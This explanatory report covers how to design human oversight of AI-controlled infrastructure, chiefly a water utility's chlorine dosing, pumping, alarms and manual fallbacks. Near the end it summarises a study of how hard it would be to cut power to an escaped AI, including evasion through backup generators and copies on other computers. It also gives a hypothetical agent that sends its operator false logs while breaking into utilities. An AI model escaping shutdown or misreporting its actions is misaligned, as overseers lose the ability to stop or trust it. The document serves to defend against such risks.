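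### Safeguards and what each protects against

Independent instruments protect against common-cause errors, but only if they are independent in practice. At the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri, pumps filled a mountaintop reservoir. In December 2005 the reservoir's level gauges read too low because their mountings had come loose. Separate probes were supposed to stop the pumps if the water rose too high, but they sat above the lowest point of the reservoir wall. Water poured over the wall and the reservoir gave way. A test that raised the water slowly while someone watched the wall would have exposed both faults.

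The water utility has three chlorine analysers where water enters the treatment tank. If all three draw water through the same thin pipe, a blockage can make all their readings wrong. The utility can check the readings by weighing its chlorine to see how much it has used. At 1.5 milligrams per litre, a day's 86.4 million litres should use about 130 kilograms. If 260 kilograms have gone, the dose was probably double, whatever the analysers showed. A simple program could do this calculation as well as a person.

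Hard limits that the AI program cannot change protect against bugs, hackers and bad decisions, provided they apply to the right quantity. Suppose engineers choose a dosing pump that can add at most 4 grams of chlorine a second. The concentration is the amount added each second divided by the flow:

4 grams per second ÷ 1,000 litres per second = 4 milligrams per litre

This equals the American limit for chlorine in drinking water, which applies to the yearly average. But if the flow drops to 250 litres per second, the same pump can produce 16 milligrams per litre. The pump's limit therefore has to change with the flow, measured by a meter that the AI program doesn't control, and dosing must stop when the flow stops. Engineers can also limit how often the program changes the dose, so that people have time to see the effect of one change before the next.

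Safety functions that are separate from the program and don't use AI protect against a failure of the whole program. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC on using them with AI-controlled equipment. At the water utility, a float switch in each reservoir starts a pump when the water gets too low, regardless of the AI program's schedule. Another safety device closes the tank's outlet if at least two of the three analysers show a dangerous chlorine level. The reservoirs then supply the city while people investigate.

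### Alarms that show what is unknown, and early handover

An alarm is more useful if it shows how uncertain the program is and comes while there is still time to find out more. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes an agent by Marot and colleagues that assists power grid operators and alerts them in advance when it has low confidence in its action. Marot and colleagues treat the operator's attention as a limited budget that every alarm draws on, so the agent cannot sound alarms constantly as a precaution.

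GridOptions, a planning tool already used in a grid control room, shows operators evidence for and against each of several options, so they have something to examine rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. The Swiss railway control system monitors trains in real time and suggests new routes, and German Railways has an automatic assistant for dispatchers. These are working examples of oversight design, but *A Conceptual Framework* doesn't measure how many bad suggestions the operators catch.

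Sterz and colleagues describe a more exact rule for when a program should hand a decision to a person. The program produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 99%, of containing the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the program acts on it; if it has several, a person chooses among them. In certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person chose from such a set.

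At the water utility, an alarm might produce the set "faulty sensor", which the program could handle, or "faulty sensor or contamination", which would go to a person. But the probability that the set includes the correct answer is an average over all alarms. If one alarm in a thousand is real contamination, the program could leave contamination out of the set every time and still include the correct answer in 99.9% of cases. The utility would have to check the method separately on real contamination, and it has very few such cases. The method also relies on new alarms resembling the old ones.

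Early handover means giving people the problem before it becomes urgent. Suppose the utility keeps four hours' supply in its reservoirs for fighting fires, and a crew needs two hours to reach a failed pumping station and start a spare pump. The alarm must then sound while six hours' supply is left, which is when the reservoirs are half full. On a hot day, when people use twice as much water, the water above the fire reserve lasts only one hour, so an alarm set at half full would sound an hour too late. The alarm should therefore depend on the time left before the water falls to the fire reserve.

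This margin can disappear even when nothing malfunctions. Electricity is often cheaper at night, so a program that minimises the bill will let the reservoirs run low during the day. It will use up the hours a crew might need because its calculation assigns no value to them. People have to set a minimum reserve and accept a higher bill.

Air traffic managers can gain time by making decisions earlier. *A Conceptual Framework* describes automated planning that spreads flights and assigns controllers up to seven days ahead, so people have ample time to review the plan. The water utility can also review its pumping plan a day ahead, but it can't know in advance when a pipe will burst.

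### Staffing for a bad day and practising without AI

Utilities need enough staff for disturbances that affect every site at once. Suppose the city has twelve pumping stations, and a crew needs 45 minutes to travel to one and check it. One crew is enough on an ordinary day. After a city-wide power cut, all twelve stations need a visit, which would take one crew nine hours and three crews three hours. As with the driverless taxis, staffing for an ordinary day fails when the requests share a cause. Borrowing crews from the next town may not help, because its power could be out too.

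Operators are less likely to lose their skills if they regularly run the system by hand. The utility could switch off its AI program for one shift a month and measure how long the operators take to bring chlorine and pressure within their limits and hold them there. Managers could compare the results with a target, such as thirty minutes, to see whether people could take over. The shifts should include hot days and equipment that is hard to operate, since success under easy conditions is weak evidence that operators could manage in harder ones. When the program returns to service after a real failure, it should at first only give advice while operators compare its choices with their own.

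### The water utility, task by task

The table gives one way to divide the work. The times depend on how fast water moves through the tank and how long the reservoirs last, so another city would need different times.

| Task | What the machine does | What a person must look at | Independent means | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dosing | Sets the dose within fixed limits | The operator compares the analysers with a separate measurement | A hand test from a different tap, and the weight of chlorine used | Every four hours, and within 30 minutes of an alarm |
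| Pump scheduling | Plans and runs the pumps above a minimum reserve | The shift supervisor checks the hours of supply left and any planned works | Reservoir gauges that do not feed the AI program | Once a shift, and within 10 minutes of a low-supply alarm |
| Disagreement between sensors | Holds the last accepted dose and marks the chlorine level as unknown | The operator finds out which reading is right | A hand test from a different tap | Within 45 minutes, or the tank's outlet closes |
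| Contamination alarm | Closes the valve between the suspect main and the reservoir | The water-quality manager decides whether to warn the public | Fresh samples, and calls to crews, hospitals and customers | Valve within a minute, first decision within 30 minutes |
| Restart after a power cut | Suggests an order and carries out one approved step at a time | A crew checks pumps and valves, and the operator approves each step | The crew's own eyes, local gauges and hand tests | Before the reservoirs fall to the fire reserve |

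A hand test every four hours is too slow to catch a sudden overdose, because some of the water leaves the tank after one hour, so the automatic limits and the outlet valve have to deal with sudden overdoses. The hand test is for slow errors, such as analysers that drift together over several weeks.

Disagreement between analysers matters most when one of the three is out for repair. Suppose the other two read 0.4 and 1.5 milligrams per litre. Their average of 0.95 looks acceptable, but if the lower reading is right, the water has too little chlorine, so the program should not average them. The operator can test water from another tap in about ten minutes. If the operator doesn't respond within 45 minutes, the outlet closes before any doubtful water can leave. Every task that waits for a person needs a similar default, one that the city can tolerate for a few hours.

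Contamination is the hardest case because fast sensors cannot identify most contaminants. They measure things such as cloudiness and chlorine, which also change when a crew opens a hydrant and stirs up rust. A standard laboratory test for bacteria takes about a day, so someone has to decide before the result arrives whether to warn the public. Closing the valve to the reservoir is a good first step for the machine because it is reversible and keeps suspect water out of storage without cutting anyone off.

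The manager's best evidence may come from outside the waterworks. In Milwaukee in 1993, a parasite that resists chlorine made about 400,000 people ill. The treated water had become cloudier than usual, but it still met the standards of the time. Health officials learned of the outbreak when people missed work and school and pharmacies ran short of diarrhoea medicine. A program could monitor pharmacy sales too, if someone had thought to include them and obtained the data. Until then, the manager needs a way to contact the hospital and the authority to issue a warning on incomplete evidence.

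A restart is dangerous because the program's information about the system is probably out of date. Crews may have opened valves by hand during the power cut, and a sensor can give misleading readings until water flows past it again. Starting every pump at once could send a pressure surge through the pipes, and the low flow at the start makes it easier to add too much chlorine. The utility usually has hours for this work, so waiting for a person to approve each step does little harm. A crew that looks at a valve also provides the evidence needed for approval. A separate position sensor on that valve could provide it too, if the sensor had kept working through the power cut.

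### What oversight costs

People are the largest regular expense. Keeping one extra operator on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each person covers perhaps 35. At $100,000 each, that is $500,000 a year, or about $1.67 per resident. Oversight can also limit a whole service. In air traffic control, according to *A Conceptual Framework*, the main limit on how many aircraft can use an airspace is the controllers' ability to monitor it. If traffic grows by 2% a year, as forecast, their work will increase by about 22% in ten years, so the industry has to train more controllers or give each one more help.

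False stops also cost money and can cause harm. Suppose each chlorine analyser wrongly shows danger on one day in a hundred. If any single analyser could close the outlet, three of them would close it needlessly about once a month. The rule that two must agree makes this much rarer:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003 per day

That is about one false stop every nine years. But if an air bubble in a shared pipe disturbs all three analysers on one day in a thousand, false stops will happen about every two years. In that case, separate pipes would help more than a fourth analyser.

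Waiting for confirmation also carries a risk. Suppose the utility ignores a contamination alarm until a second station further along the pipe also detects contamination, and water takes 40 minutes to get there. At 100 litres a second, 240,000 litres will pass the first station in that time. Acting on the first alarm avoids this delay but means acting on many false ones. The utility can limit both problems by taking harmless steps immediately and waiting for more evidence before taking steps that could do harm. It can close a valve that protects the reservoir after a single alarm, but it should need more evidence to cut off a district, because low pressure can draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes and leave firefighters without water.

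### Who can stop the system?

Conscious Entities' *The Kill Switch* (2016) argues that if people unplug a computer running air traffic control, the planes still have to land. It makes this argument in response to a colleague's belief that computers could never be dangerous because someone could always pull the plug. It suggests having simpler backup systems, and tools that people can take away from the main AI and use by hand.

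A program can be difficult to shut down even if it doesn't resist. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that software engineers try to remove all single points of failure and even plan for someone pulling out the power supply. Features that protect a service from accidents can therefore also keep it running when people want it to stop. This problem would remain even if Fowler is right that AI will never be able to "take control" because it doesn't perceive reality, and people therefore never have to fight a program to switch it off.

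The Brown University report *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether American authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

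Cutting the power is the last of six steps in their analysis. The first five are detecting the problem, withdrawing the system's network access and passwords, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, and forcing internet companies to disconnect the data centre. Any of these can fail. For example, a developer cannot shut down copies on computers it doesn't control, and disconnecting a data centre means reaching every company that links it to the internet.

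Even cutting off grid power may not stop the computers, because on-site backup generators or batteries can keep data centres running, as they did in two recent events. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller and less visible sites could host it. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

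Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a medium-sized firm adapts an AI agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities, and sends the firm false logs. The victims' defenders respond, but the agent adapts faster than they do, and the firm doesn't know to stop it because its own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The case shows why overseers need independent evidence of what an agent is doing as much as they need a working stop button.

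Most of these obstacles don't apply to the water utility if it wants to stop its own program, because it doesn't have to find the data centre or go to court. It can install a physical switch at the plant that cuts the AI program off from the pumps and valves and gives control to simple local controllers. The program could keep running elsewhere without affecting the water. The switch would also help against an outside agent that had taken over the AI program, unless the agent had reached the local controllers too.

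Each task needs its own fallback when the program is switched off. Chlorine dosing must continue while water is flowing, because untreated water can carry disease, so a simple controller should keep adding a fixed amount per litre. The main pumps can stop until the reservoirs fall to the fire reserve, which may take eight hours or only two, depending on how low the program has already let the water get. Alarm sorting can stop, but operators then have to deal with every alarm themselves and need a short list of the most important ones.

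If someone has compromised the local controllers as well, crews have to run the pumps from the switches beside them. That works only if the utility has kept those switches and enough people who have used them. Pendleton and colleagues want protective measures in place now, because reversing course will become harder and more expensive as infrastructure comes to depend on AI. A utility that removes its manual controls to save on maintenance may be unable to supply water after it switches off the AI program.
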